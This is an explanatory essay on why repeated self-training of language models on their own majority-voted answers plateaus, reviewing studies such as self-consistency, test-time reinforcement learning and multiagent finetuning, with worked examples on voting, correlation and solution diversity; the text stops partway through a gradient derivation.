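# Why repeated self-training on a language model's majority-voted answers plateaus, and the part that similar training data plays

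## How a model is trained on its own majority answers

Self-training on majority answers is a way to improve a language model, a program that generates text, on questions without an answer key. The model solves each question several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Further training then makes the solutions that reached that answer more likely. The method suits mathematics problems and multiple-choice tests, where a program can easily check whether two solutions reach the same answer. It is used mostly because reliable answers cost more to obtain than questions. The first pass usually raises accuracy. Later passes tend to help less, and some runs end with a less accurate model than they had halfway through.

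### One round, step by step

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same question gets the same solution every time. Picking at random according to the probabilities can produce many different solutions to the same question.

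The *sampling temperature*, T, sets how random that choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at T = 1 but become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. The lower the temperature, the more likely the program is to choose the most probable token.

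*Entropy* measures how spread out such probabilities are. It is the sum of −p log p over all the options, and in this example it falls from 1.30 bits to 0.86 bits when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5. Low entropy means that the model nearly always writes the same thing, which may still be wrong. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing low entropy with correctness when they define the measure in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

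A round of self-training starts with a set of questions without answers. The model samples several *reasoning paths* for each question, which are written-out solutions that each end in a final answer. A program extracts and counts the final answers. The most frequent one is the *majority answer*, even if it has less than half of the votes, and the fraction of paths that end in it is its *vote share*. A filter then discards every path that ends in a different answer.

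Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, illustrate the filter with the problem of finding a family's total restaurant bill. The family orders an appetizer for 10 dollars and four entrees at 20 dollars each, and tips 20 percent of the total. In one reasoning path, the food comes to 90 dollars, which is multiplied by 1.2 to give 108. A second path omits the appetizer from both the food total and the tip, which gives 96. The third adds an 18-dollar tip to the 90 dollars, which also gives 108. The majority answer is therefore 108, with a vote share of two thirds, and only the two paths that reach it go into the training set.

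The filter compares only final answers, so a path that reached 108 through two mistakes that canceled out would pass. If most paths had left out the appetizer, the filter would have kept those paths and thrown away the correct solution.

The last step is *finetuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, selected set of texts. Here those texts are the model's own surviving paths, and each training step slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those paths more probable. In the next round, the finetuned model samples new paths for the questions and a new vote takes place.

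### Three ways to count correct answers

Whether such a loop has "improved" a model depends on the measure used. Suppose a model attempts four questions five times each, and someone who knows the correct answers checks the results.

| True answer | Five sampled answers | Correct paths | Majority answer | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 7 | 4 | 12 (right) | 80% |
| 30 | 30, 30, 25, 28, 33 | 2 | 30 (right) | 40% |
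| 9 | 6, 6, 6, 9, 4 | 1 | 6 (wrong) | 60% |
| 50 | 45, 45, 40, 55, 60 | 0 | 45 (wrong) | 40% |

*Single-sample accuracy*, or pass@1, is how often one sampled path is correct. Seven of the 20 paths are correct, so pass@1 is 35 percent. *Majority accuracy*, or maj@n, is how often the majority answer of n paths is correct. The majority answer is correct on two of the four questions, so maj@5 is 50 percent. *Coverage*, or pass@k, is how often at least one of k paths is correct. Three of the four questions have at least one correct path, so pass@5 is 75 percent.

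The filter would keep 11 of these 20 paths, and six of the 11 are correct. Filtering would raise the share of correct paths from 35 percent to 55 percent, but nearly half of the training set would still be wrong.

Coverage is the highest of these numbers and the hardest to use. A model that solves a question one time in 20 has about an 81 percent chance of producing at least one correct path among 32, but this training loop has no way to identify which path is correct. Coverage can be much higher than majority accuracy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 paths per problem from a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Single-sample accuracy was about 27 percent, majority accuracy levelled off at 45 percent, and coverage reached 88 percent.

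Stronger models have a smaller gap between how often the majority vote is right and how often the correct answer appears among the samples, but the gap remains. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples per question from three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and the correct answer appeared in at least one sample in 87.7 percent. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43 percent of the time.

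### Why a vote can beat a single sample

Majority voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. If a question has only two possible answers and the model gets it right 60 percent of the time, the majority of three independent paths is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 percent, and adding more paths moves that figure towards 100 percent. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of three is right about 35 percent of the time, and adding more paths moves that figure towards zero.

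*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally separates two ways a vote can fail. The sample may be too small to reveal the model's most common answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. For a two-answer question, the paper bounds the chance of the first failure by exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where m is the number of sampled paths and p is the chance that one path is correct. With p = 0.7 and 33 paths, the vote misses the model's most common answer at most about 7 percent of the time. With p = 0.3 the bound is the same, but the most common answer is now the wrong one, so the vote is wrong at least about 93 percent of the time, and sampling more paths does not fix this.

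Most questions have far more than two possible answers, and different mistakes tend to lead to different numbers. The correct answer can therefore win with well under half of the votes, as it does in the table for the question whose answer is 30. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) based their voting method on this idea in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They proposed that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. In the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, the small Llama model was right more than half of the time on only 20 percent of the problems, yet its vote was right on 45 percent. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with varied wrong answers.

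Scattered errors also explain why answers with a larger share of the votes are more likely to be correct. If reasoning paths rarely make the same mistake, few of them will reach the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues (2022) found that agreement among paths correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, and Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on the GSM8K training questions.

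Self-training gives doubtful majorities less weight, even if the filter sets no minimum vote share, because each question contributes only the solutions that reach its majority answer. If 30 of 32 paths agree, the question adds 30 solutions to the training set; if only six agree, it adds six.

However, the correlation holds across many questions and is weak evidence about any particular one. If a mistake is easy to make on a question, most paths may contain it, and the wrong answer will then look as well supported as a right one. In the table, the wrong answer, 6, has 60 percent of the vote, and the right answer, 30, has 40 percent.

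### The 2022 experiment

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a way to get better answers from a finished model without further training. On GSM8K, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 56.5 percent with one greedy path and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 sampled paths. Answering every question 40 times takes much more computation than answering it once, and they suggested using the votes as training data so that a model might get the same benefit from a single path.

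Huang and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers later in the same year, also using PaLM-540B. They sampled 32 paths for each training question at a temperature of 0.7 and kept every path that reached the majority answer. They used no labels, and the only worked solutions from outside the model were a few human-written examples in the prompts. To keep the model from overfitting to one style of prompt, they turned each kept path into four training examples, with or without worked examples in front and with either the full reasoning or just the final answer. A single question could yield up to 128 training examples. They finetuned the model for 10,000 steps.

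On the GSM8K test questions, single-path accuracy rose from 56.5 to 73.5 percent, and majority accuracy rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent. Majority accuracy also rose by 1.1 to 4.8 points on the other five datasets in the study.

Three details make the comparison slightly inexact. The single-path baseline uses greedy decoding, so it only approximates pass@1, the average accuracy over random samples. The vote before training used 40 paths and the vote after it used 32, but this probably matters little because accuracy had nearly levelled off by 15 paths. The authors chose a temperature of 1.2 for the later vote after comparing several settings on test questions, and they attribute the higher optimum to lower entropy after finetuning. These differences could not plausibly account for a gain of 17 points on a single path.

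The model seems to have learned mainly from the reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained it on the majority answers alone, without the written-out steps, single-path accuracy reached only 61.6 percent. This is an early hint that the content of the solutions kept for training matters, as well as whether their final answers are correct.

After finetuning, the model reached 73.5 percent accuracy with a single reasoning path, nearly matching the 74.4 percent it had reached before with a majority vote over 40 paths. Its majority-vote accuracy rose to 82.1 percent, so it could label questions for a second round more accurately than the original model had for the first. The study ran only one round, so it doesn't test whether repeating the process brings further gains.

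### Separate rounds and continuous rewards

Later researchers repeated the loop in two forms. In *finetuning by rounds*, the model labels the whole question set, trains on the surviving paths for a long stretch, and then votes again. The labels stay fixed while the model changes. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues note in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that such work had typically stopped after one or a few rounds.

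The other form is *vote-rewarded reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a numerical reward for what it has just produced. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a path gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the current majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. It is called "test-time" because the model trains on the unlabelled questions of the test it is about to take. The program samples 64 paths per question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues developed much the same loop at about the same time. Each of their updates uses just 16 questions, with 32 paths per question, and the updated model then labels the next batch.

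The reward version has fresher labels, and it also uses the losing paths, which finetuning by rounds leaves out. Zuo and colleagues mostly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of a question's paths from each path's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. In the restaurant example, the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, with an average of two thirds. The two paths that end in 108 each get a score of about +0.71, and the path that ends in 96 gets about −1.41. Training then makes the 108 paths more likely and the 96 path less likely.

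Results from one form may therefore not hold for the other. With continuous rewards, an improvement or a new mistake in the model can affect the labels within a single update, whereas with separate rounds the labels stay fixed until the next vote.

### Three things that can grow alike

People often say that self-training suffers from a lack of diversity. The word covers at least three things, which need not move together.

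*Answer diversity* is how much the final answers to one question differ. Bay and Yearick measure it with an effective number of answers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared answer shares. This number is about 1.5 for the question in the table whose true answer is 12 and about 3.6 for the one whose true answer is 50. The filter is designed to remove answer diversity by keeping only paths that end in the same answer for each question.

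*Solution diversity* is how much the paths differ in method and wording, whatever answer they reach. The two surviving restaurant paths both reach 108 but differ a little in method, since one multiplies by 1.2 and the other adds a separate tip. A training set can have no answer diversity within each question and still have plenty of solution diversity. Huang and colleagues (2023) state in the abstract of the conference version of their paper that finetuning on diverse reasoning paths is critical for self-improvement.

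*Question diversity* is how widely the training questions range in subject and difficulty. In the 2022 experiment, Huang and colleagues had PaLM-540B write new questions from a seed of 10 real ones, then trained it on the new questions. Its single-path accuracy on GSM8K reached 66.2 percent, compared with 73.5 percent when it was trained on the real training questions. A narrower range of questions may partly explain the lower score, but the generated questions could also have been worse in other ways.

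*Homogeneity* is low diversity in the training data, and it can likewise concern answers, solutions or questions.

### Why the gains should stop at all

After the single round of 2022, the vote still beat a single path by 8.6 points on GSM8K, about half the 17.9-point gap before training. This seemed to leave room for another round to help, but repeated runs commonly reach a *plateau*, where later rounds add little or no accuracy. Some go on to *collapse*, where accuracy falls steeply and the model's answers become nearly uniform. Shafayat and colleagues saw early gains that rivalled those from training on true answers, then a collapse when training continued for longer.

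There are four main explanations for the plateau, and more than one may be true. The solutions kept for training may become more alike each round, so that the model trains on near-copies of what it already writes. The model may have nothing more to learn from the majority answer once a single sampled solution is about as accurate. Wrong majority answers may also become fixed. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its vote share grows over the rounds. Finally, a fixed set of questions may run out of useful ones, leaving only easy questions on which all the sampled solutions already agree and hard ones on which the vote doesn't help identify the right answer.

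## The case that similar solutions stop the gains

The first explanation is that the solutions kept for training are too much alike. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Multiagent Finetuning*. They had copies of a language model discuss each question and then vote on the answer. They argue that the resulting solutions are accurate but often similar in style and method, so a model that trains on them round after round stops improving.

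A lack of diversity among solutions could make the gains fade even if an answer key replaced the vote and every solution in the training set reached the true answer, because the model learns little from a correct solution it would have written anyway. Finetuning makes each token of a training text more probable, and in the standard method the push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The push is therefore 70 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.30 as for one with a probability of 0.99. Once a model writes nearly all its solutions in the same way, training on more of them barely changes it.

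That would explain a plateau. Any explanation of why later rounds might also make a model worse has to involve the majority vote.

### From similar solutions to a weaker vote

The argument is that training on similar solutions makes a model more likely to use one method. Its attempts at a question then differ less, so a majority vote among them improves less on a single attempt. Training on the solutions this vote selects then improves the model less in the next round.

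The project page for *Multiagent Finetuning* includes the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108?" The answer is 9. Suppose a model knows three methods. Two of them, Euclid's algorithm (repeated division with remainder) and prime factorization, give 9. The third is a shortcut that divides both numbers by the first common factor the model finds. The model divides by 3, misses that the quotients, 105 and 36, are also divisible by 3, and answers 3.

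If the model takes the shortcut 40 percent of the time, 9 will usually win a large vote. But the shortcut may work on most of the other training questions, and training on those could raise its use to 70 percent. The vote on this question would then go to 3, with a large vote share. This narrowing does no harm on most questions, because the favoured method is right, but it causes errors on questions where that method fails and the other methods would have outvoted it.

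Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, estimate how much independent evidence a vote contains. They count K sampled paths as worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)c)

independent ones, where c is the correlation between the correctness of two paths, measured across many questions. It equals the variance of the model's accuracy from question to question, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy.

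Imagine three models that are all right 60 percent of the time on average:

| Accuracy on individual questions | c | What 32 paths count as |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 32 |
| 90% on half of them, 30% on the other half | 0.375 | about 2.5 |
| 100% on six in ten, 0% on the rest | 1 | 1 |

With the accuracies in the bottom row, a vote adds nothing to a single path.

On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that 32 paths from each counted as only 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, c was about 0.59. A single path from that model was right 79.2 percent of the time, and more than half of its 32 paths were right on 81.9 percent of questions. The second figure would have been almost 100 percent with the same independent chance of success for every path on every question.

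These results support one step of the argument, that extra attempts add little when attempts succeed and fail together. They don't show that attempts do so because they use similar methods. As Yu and colleagues point out, paths sampled from one model with one prompt are independent draws once the question is fixed. Their c also reflects differences in difficulty, so a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions gives a high c even if every path uses a new method. Yu and colleagues also measured finished models and did not follow a model through rounds of self-training.

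A further experiment varied the methods directly by giving each of eight paths a different prompt template, including one for algebra and one for estimation. The correlation fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and test, and the average reduction was 16 percent. The vote's accuracy changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried a similar idea on 50 olympiad-level problems, with no more success. With identical prompts for all eight voters, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs (standard deviation 1.7). Nitarach then told some of the voters to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. When all eight voters used the same alternative strategy, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. Nitarach concludes that weaker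 strategies lose more in accuracy than they gain in independence. Single runs can't establish that the mixtures did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

Nitarach also reports a negative correlation between attempts on every problem where it could be calculated, and infers that diverse prompts had no correlation left to remove. That inference fails because the paper's formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts at one problem, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers.

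A new method helps a vote only if it is nearly as accurate as the favoured one or succeeds where the favoured one fails. Different prompts did not reliably produce such methods in either study. Subramaniam and colleagues tried to create useful differences through training instead.

### Training each copy on its own solutions

Their procedure starts with six identical copies of one model. Three are *generators*, which write first solutions, and three are *critics*, which revise them. The training questions have no answer key.

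Each generator solves a question without seeing what the others wrote. Each critic then receives its own generator's solution and a summary of the other two, and writes a new solution. The paper calls these two stages "rounds" of debate, but both belong to a single round of self-training. The three critics' answers then go to a vote, and the winning answer is treated as correct.

The copies now train separately. Each generator trains only on those of its own first solutions that match the majority answer. Each critic trains on debate records that start with its generator's solution and end with its own solution, which must match the majority answer. In some records the generator's answer differs from the majority answer and the critic corrects it, while in others it already matches and the critic keeps it. The proportion of each is set so that critics learn both to fix mistakes and to leave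 good solutions alone.

Suppose the first generator answers the question about 315 and 108 with Euclid's algorithm, the second with prime factors and the third with the faulty shortcut, which gives 3. All three critics settle on 9. The first two generators then train on their own solutions. The third gets no training example from this question, but its critic gets an example of correcting 3 to 9. Over many questions, the copies can develop different habits. The paper's appendix illustrates this with a small mathematical model.

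For comparison, they finetuned a single model on all the solutions that matched the majority answer, keeping the debate and the vote the same. In the example, that model would train on both Euclid's algorithm and the prime factors.

So the pool should be at least as varied as the data that any one generator receives. Separate training does not give each generator a more varied set of solutions to learn from, and if anything the set is narrower. The models differ from one another, and this variety helps because they later work together. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a diverse group keeps improving than of whether diverse training data keep one model improving.

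The generators' data also differ from the debate results reported as similar. Each generator trains on what it wrote before the debate, whereas each critic writes after receiving a summary of the other solutions. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the debate itself.

When the trained group takes a test, the generators write solutions, the critics revise them and a vote decides the answer. The score therefore measures six models working together. It is closer to majority accuracy than to single-sample accuracy, and it doesn't show how good any one copy has become. The group also takes more resources to train and run, which the authors list as its main limitation.

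### Five rounds on competition mathematics

The main test used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Subramaniam and colleagues drew 500 training problems and another 500 test problems from the three easiest levels. They ran five rounds, using the same training questions each time, with small open models including Phi-3 (4 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

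| Accuracy on 500 MATH test questions | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| One untuned model | 45.6% | 16.6% |
| Untuned copies with debate and a vote | 53.4% | 18.2% |
| Trained group after round 1 | 58.8% | 22.5% |
| Trained group after round 5 | 66.0% | 28.2% |

The single model's accuracy, by contrast, peaked after one round and then began to fall. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to its own solutions and settled on a narrow range of responses. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 showed the same contrast between the group and the single model. The LLaMA-3 group also kept improving on a harder version of the test, with questions from all five levels.

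The reported improvement over five rounds is from 58.8 to 66.0 percent for Phi-3 and from 22.5 to 28.2 percent for Mistral, but both starting figures already include one round of training. Compared with a single untuned model, the Phi-3 group gained 20.4 points. Debate and voting without any training account for 7.8 of these points, the first round of training for 5.4, and the next four rounds for 7.2. For Mistral, the corresponding figures are 1.6, 4.3 and 5.7 points.

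The group's gains therefore shrank as well. After the first round, they averaged 1.8 points a round for Phi-3 and 1.4 for Mistral, about a third of what the first round had added. Part of this slowdown may be unrelated to diversity, at least for Phi-3, because its generators were trained with a smaller step size in the runs with several rounds.

The standard errors are about 2 points, which is more than the average gain in any of the later rounds. The total gains over those four rounds are more certain. If the scores after rounds 1 and 5 were independent, each model's total gain would be a little over twice its standard error, and the real uncertainty is probably smaller because both scores come from the same 500 questions. But a test of 500 questions produces standard errors of roughly this size by itself, so they don't include how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

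Mistral's scores also cast doubt on the claim that the voted solutions are accurate but alike. Before training, debate and voting answered only 18.2 percent of the test questions correctly. If the vote did about as well on the 500 training questions, it was right on 91 and wrong on 409. At most three final solutions can support each right answer, and at least one must support each wrong one. So at most 273 of 682 surviving solutions, or 40 percent, could have reached the true answer in the first round. The single Mistral model stopped improving on data that were mostly wrong, and similarity may not have been the cause. The Phi-3 results fit the similarity explanation better, because untuned copies of Phi-3 got 53.4 percent of the answers right.

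### What the diversity measures show

If similarity is the cause, the single model's solutions should become more alike as its accuracy falls, and the group's solutions should stay varied. Subramaniam and colleagues checked this with four measures.

*Embedding dissimilarity* is the closest measure of solution diversity. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The authors embedded each solution with an older language model, T5-3B. They then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and subtracted the result from 1. They included only solutions that matched the majority answer, so differences between final answers don't affect the measure. Over five rounds, it held roughly steady for the group and dropped markedly for the single model. However, the measure doesn't separate method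 from wording, so two accounts of Euclid's algorithm in different words also count as dissimilar.

Another measure, the *likelihood of a solution under another agent*, is based on how probable some critics' solutions are according to a critic that did not write them. It is reported as the negative logarithm of that probability, so a higher value means a less likely solution. This value rose over the rounds for the group and fell for the single model.

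The comparison favours the group from the start. On average, the negative log-likelihood of one agent's text under another equals the first agent's entropy plus the *KL divergence* between the two. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q, and is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all outcomes. In the single-model runs, all the agents are the same model, so the divergence is zero and only the entropy remains. Separately trained copies get a higher score as soon as they differ at all, whether or not the difference is useful.

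The authors also measured KL divergence on its own. They used Gemma-2, an outside model, to estimate the probabilities of the agents' responses, and averaged the divergence over all pairs of agents. It was consistently higher for the group than for the single model. For LLaMA-3, they also measured how far the trained agents had diverged from the original model, and the critics had generally diverged the most. This second comparison measures only change from the original, and three copies could all change a great deal in the same direction and still be similar to one another.

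The simplest measure is *one minus consensus*, where consensus is the share of agents whose final answer matches the majority answer. It stayed about level for the group and dropped sharply for the single model. It measures answer diversity, and it falls whenever a model becomes more reliable. Suppose three agents answer a question with only two possible answers, and each is right with probability p. The expected value of the measure is then p(1 − p). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected value falls from 0.24 to 0.09, even if the agents use the same mix of methods.

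Greater reliability can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the single model's answers agreed more and more while its accuracy fell. The group's accuracy rose while its answers kept disagreeing about as much as before. Both observations fit the idea that the single model's solutions had narrowed, but they would also fit if wrong majority answers had become fixed.

All these comparisons share a further weakness. The group's solutions come from critics after a debate, while the single model's are separate samples produced without debate. The two sets therefore differ in how they were produced as well as in how the models were trained.

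In the paper's plot of embedding dissimilarity, a measure of diversity, against accuracy for Phi-3 and Mistral across the rounds, the two tended to rise together. This correlation rests on very few points. With five independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and successive rounds of one run are not independent. The correlation also doesn't establish that similarity lowers accuracy, because too many passes over the same 500 questions could make a model's solutions more alike and separately make it less accurate.

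### Other reasons the group might do better

The group and the single model differ in more than diversity. A question can add up to three solutions to the pool but only one to each generator's data, so the single model may train on up to three times as many solutions per round as each generator. If the single model overfitted, the amount of training could be part of the reason. The group also has critics trained to correct mistakes, and accuracy fell when an ablation removed only the critics.

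The value of the debate is in dispute. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debates among five untuned agents with a simple vote among five separate answers. Averaged over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 percent alone, 73.8 percent with the best form of debate and 76.9 percent with the vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent.

They offer a mathematical model of why debate adds so little. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, answers at random in proportion to the tallies, and then adds one for each answer it sees. Suppose five agents all start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. On average, three will answer correctly and two won't, so the expected tallies after a full exchange are 6 and 4. The chance of a right answer therefore stays at 60 percent on average. This makes it a *martingale*, a process whose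 expected next value equals its current value.

The conclusion assumes that agents only count answers and never judge the reasoning behind them. An agent that can recognise a sound argument would do better. Choi and colleagues improved debates by giving correct responses more influence, and critics that train on corrected mistakes may gain a similar advantage. If so, the group's accuracy could rise over the rounds because its critics get better at correcting mistakes, even if its generators become no more varied.

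Subramaniam and colleagues found that, before any training, Phi-3 scored 53.4 percent on MATH with debate and 47.2 percent with a plain vote among three agents. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), from researchers at Meta, also found that debate gives a richer training signal than a single vote. Training worked best when the models learned to prefer the majority's full reasoning to the minority's. In both studies, the benefit could come from better solutions as easily as from more varied ones.

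*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) adds more recent support. It describes training Qwen3.6-27B on records of several agents working together on research tasks. After one cycle, the trained model beat the original in 68.3 percent of comparisons. A model trained on a single agent's work won 64.0 percent, although it had about 1.4 times as much training text. The paper links the benefits of teamwork to how agents pass information to one another, which is a different mechanism from keeping their solutions varied.

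There is also evidence that a loop can stall without a vote. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports five rounds of self-training with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. With STaR, which uses an answer key to select the model's own solutions, accuracy rose and then declined, as it did for the single model on MATH. Wrong majority answers can't explain the decline, since there was no vote. Similar solutions could, but the paper suggests that the model overfitted to easy examples. With the paper's own method, which collects more solutions to hard questions, accuracy rose in all five rounds, though by less each time.

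## How solutions grow alike from round to round

Similar solutions can explain the plateau only if something in the loop makes them more alike with each round. The majority vote discards every solution whose final answer differs from the majority's, but it doesn't favor one method over another when both reach the majority answer. If one of those methods is lost, something other than the vote must have contributed.

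### What the vote removes and what it leaves

The filter immediately leaves only one answer to each question in the training data. Finetuning on that data then makes the model's next answers agree with each other more often, which affects how much later votes can add.

Question diversity changes less. The questions stay the same, but those the model already answers consistently are overrepresented in the training set because they yield more solutions.

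Majority voting does not by itself reduce solution diversity among the paths that reach the majority answer. Take the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108 again, and suppose the model uses Euclid's algorithm in 45 percent of its paths, prime factors in 15 percent and the faulty shortcut in 40 percent. The majority answer is 9, with 60 percent of the vote. Voting removes the shortcut, so three quarters of the surviving paths use Euclid's algorithm and a quarter use prime factors. The ratio between these two methods is still three to one, and a model that learned to reproduce the surviving paths exactly would preserve that ratio.

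*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same arithmetic as a bias. It proves that, if training could reach every correct path, each would gain probability in proportion to what it already had. In this example, Euclid's algorithm gains 30 points and prime factors gain 10. The gap in points widens but the ratio stays the same, so this effect alone can't make one successful method replace another.

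### Methods that agree more often gain ground

The mix of methods shifts when one method reaches the majority answer more often than another. Suppose method X reaches it 90 percent of the time and method Y, which involves longer calculations, 60 percent of the time. If the model starts by using each method in 50 of 100 paths, 45 of X's paths and 30 of Y's reach the majority answer and enter the training set, so X makes up 60 percent of it. If the rates stay fixed and the model copies the training set's mix of methods, the ratio of X to Y grows by half in every round.

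| | Share of paths using X | Paths that reach the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 75.0% |
| After round 1 | 60% | 78.0% |
| After round 2 | 69% | 80.8% |
| After round 3 | 77% | 83.1% |
| After round 4 | 84% | 85.1% |

In this example, the model improves by narrowing to its more reliable method. If the majority answers are correct, the last column is the model's single-sample accuracy, which rises as the model stops using Y. The improvement in each round equals the variance of the methods' success rates divided by their average, so it shrinks as X takes over, and accuracy can never pass 90 percent. Accuracy plateaus as the solutions become less diverse, but a model that kept using both methods equally would stay at 75 percent. Losing Y does harm only if Y succeeds on some questions where X fails.

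The later rows of the table depend on the assumption that the rates stay fixed. Of Y's paths, the model trains only on the successful ones, so it may learn to make fewer mistakes with Y. If it stopped making them entirely, both methods would always reach the majority answer and X's share would stop growing at 60 percent. The later rows therefore apply only to mistakes that finetuning doesn't fix. Paths are selected for matching the majority answer even when it is wrong, so if most paths share an error, the method that reliably produces it gains share.

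### Rare methods drop out by chance

A method can disappear even if it is as reliable as the others, because the loop keeps only a limited number of paths for each question. Suppose that 20 percent of the paths that reach the majority answer use a certain method, and that three of these paths are picked at random for the training set. The most likely outcome is that none of the three uses the method, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51 percent. The method makes up one third of the three paths 38 percent of the time, two thirds 10 percent of the time, and all of them 1 percent of the time. Its expected share is still 20 percent, so the selection isn't biased against it.

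*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives a general rule for such losses. If N samples completely replace the old distribution, each round removes on average 1/N of the remaining diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen paths use different methods. After five rounds, only 13 percent of the original diversity would remain with three samples, compared with 85 percent with 32, the number that Huang and colleagues drew for each question. Chance determines which method survives, a process that population geneticists call genetic drift.

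Real training should lose less than this, because finetuning moves a model only part of the way towards its training data, and a model can apply a method learned on one question to another. In the five-round experiment on competition mathematics, 500 questions with up to three surviving solutions each could supply the single model with up to 1,500 solutions. A method that appeared in a fifth of those would not disappear by chance. Methods that suit only a few questions are more likely to be lost that way.

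A method can also remain in the training set as a whole while disappearing from individual questions. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tests whether this matters with two finetuning sets, each half written reasoning and half computer code. In one set, each problem comes with only one kind of solution. In the other, every problem comes with both. When the model was trained on the second set, its coverage stayed stable over repeated passes through the data, apart from a small drop at large numbers of samples, and it could still produce either kind of solution. A voting loop that keeps only one or two paths per question may end up closer to the first set, even if its overall mix of methods is even.

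Random choices can also repeat from round to round if the loop reuses its seed, the starting number that determines a program's random picks when it samples text. *Break Step* (2026) studies loops that reuse one seed in every generation, so that accidents of sampling can build up instead of averaging out. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, all run through the same fixed-seed loop, lost variety of wording at clearly different speeds. StableLM-2-1.6B was among the fastest and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest.

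### One model narrows while a group stays varied

Subramaniam and colleagues add another route to narrowing in the small mathematical model in their appendix. It concerns topics, although the same reasoning could apply to methods. A language model answers questions on topics A, B and C, and its skill on each is the fraction it gets right. Every skill starts at about a third. In each round the model trains on the questions it answered correctly, so it gets more practice where it is already better. Its skill on topic A becomes

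S_A × (1 + S_A / (S_A + S_B + S_C)),

and the same rule applies to B and C. The three skills are then rescaled to add up to one, which stands for the model's limited capacity.

Suppose that by luck a model starts with a skill of 40 percent on topic A and 30 percent on each of two others. Its skill on topic A then rises to 42, 44, 47, 51 and 56 percent over five rounds, and continues towards 100 percent while the other two shrink towards zero. Another copy might happen to start with a lead on topic B and specialise there. Each copy narrows, so the only variety left is between copies. According to the appendix, this is why a group of separately trained models can stay diverse.

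The model shows specialisation without improvement. Because the skills always add up to one, average accuracy over three equally common topics stays at a third, so the model can't explain why gains stop. Variety across the group also isn't guaranteed. If three copies each settle on a topic independently and at random, they cover all three topics only 22 percent of the time and all pick the same one 11 percent of the time.

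Even a group of copies that covers every topic would have trouble with a plain majority vote. On a question about topic A, the copy that specialises in A is right and the other two are wrong. If those two give the same answer, it wins the vote, unless the group has critics that recognise the sound solution.

### Why exact samples should change nothing on average

Finetuning on one's own output might seem certain to strengthen existing habits, with or without a vote. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show why this need not happen. Their argument concerns the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to a model's internal numbers. For an output y with probability p(y), the adjustment follows the gradient of log p(y), written ∇ log p(y). If the outputs are exact samples from the model, the average adjustment is

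Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity that the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, whatever the model's parameters.

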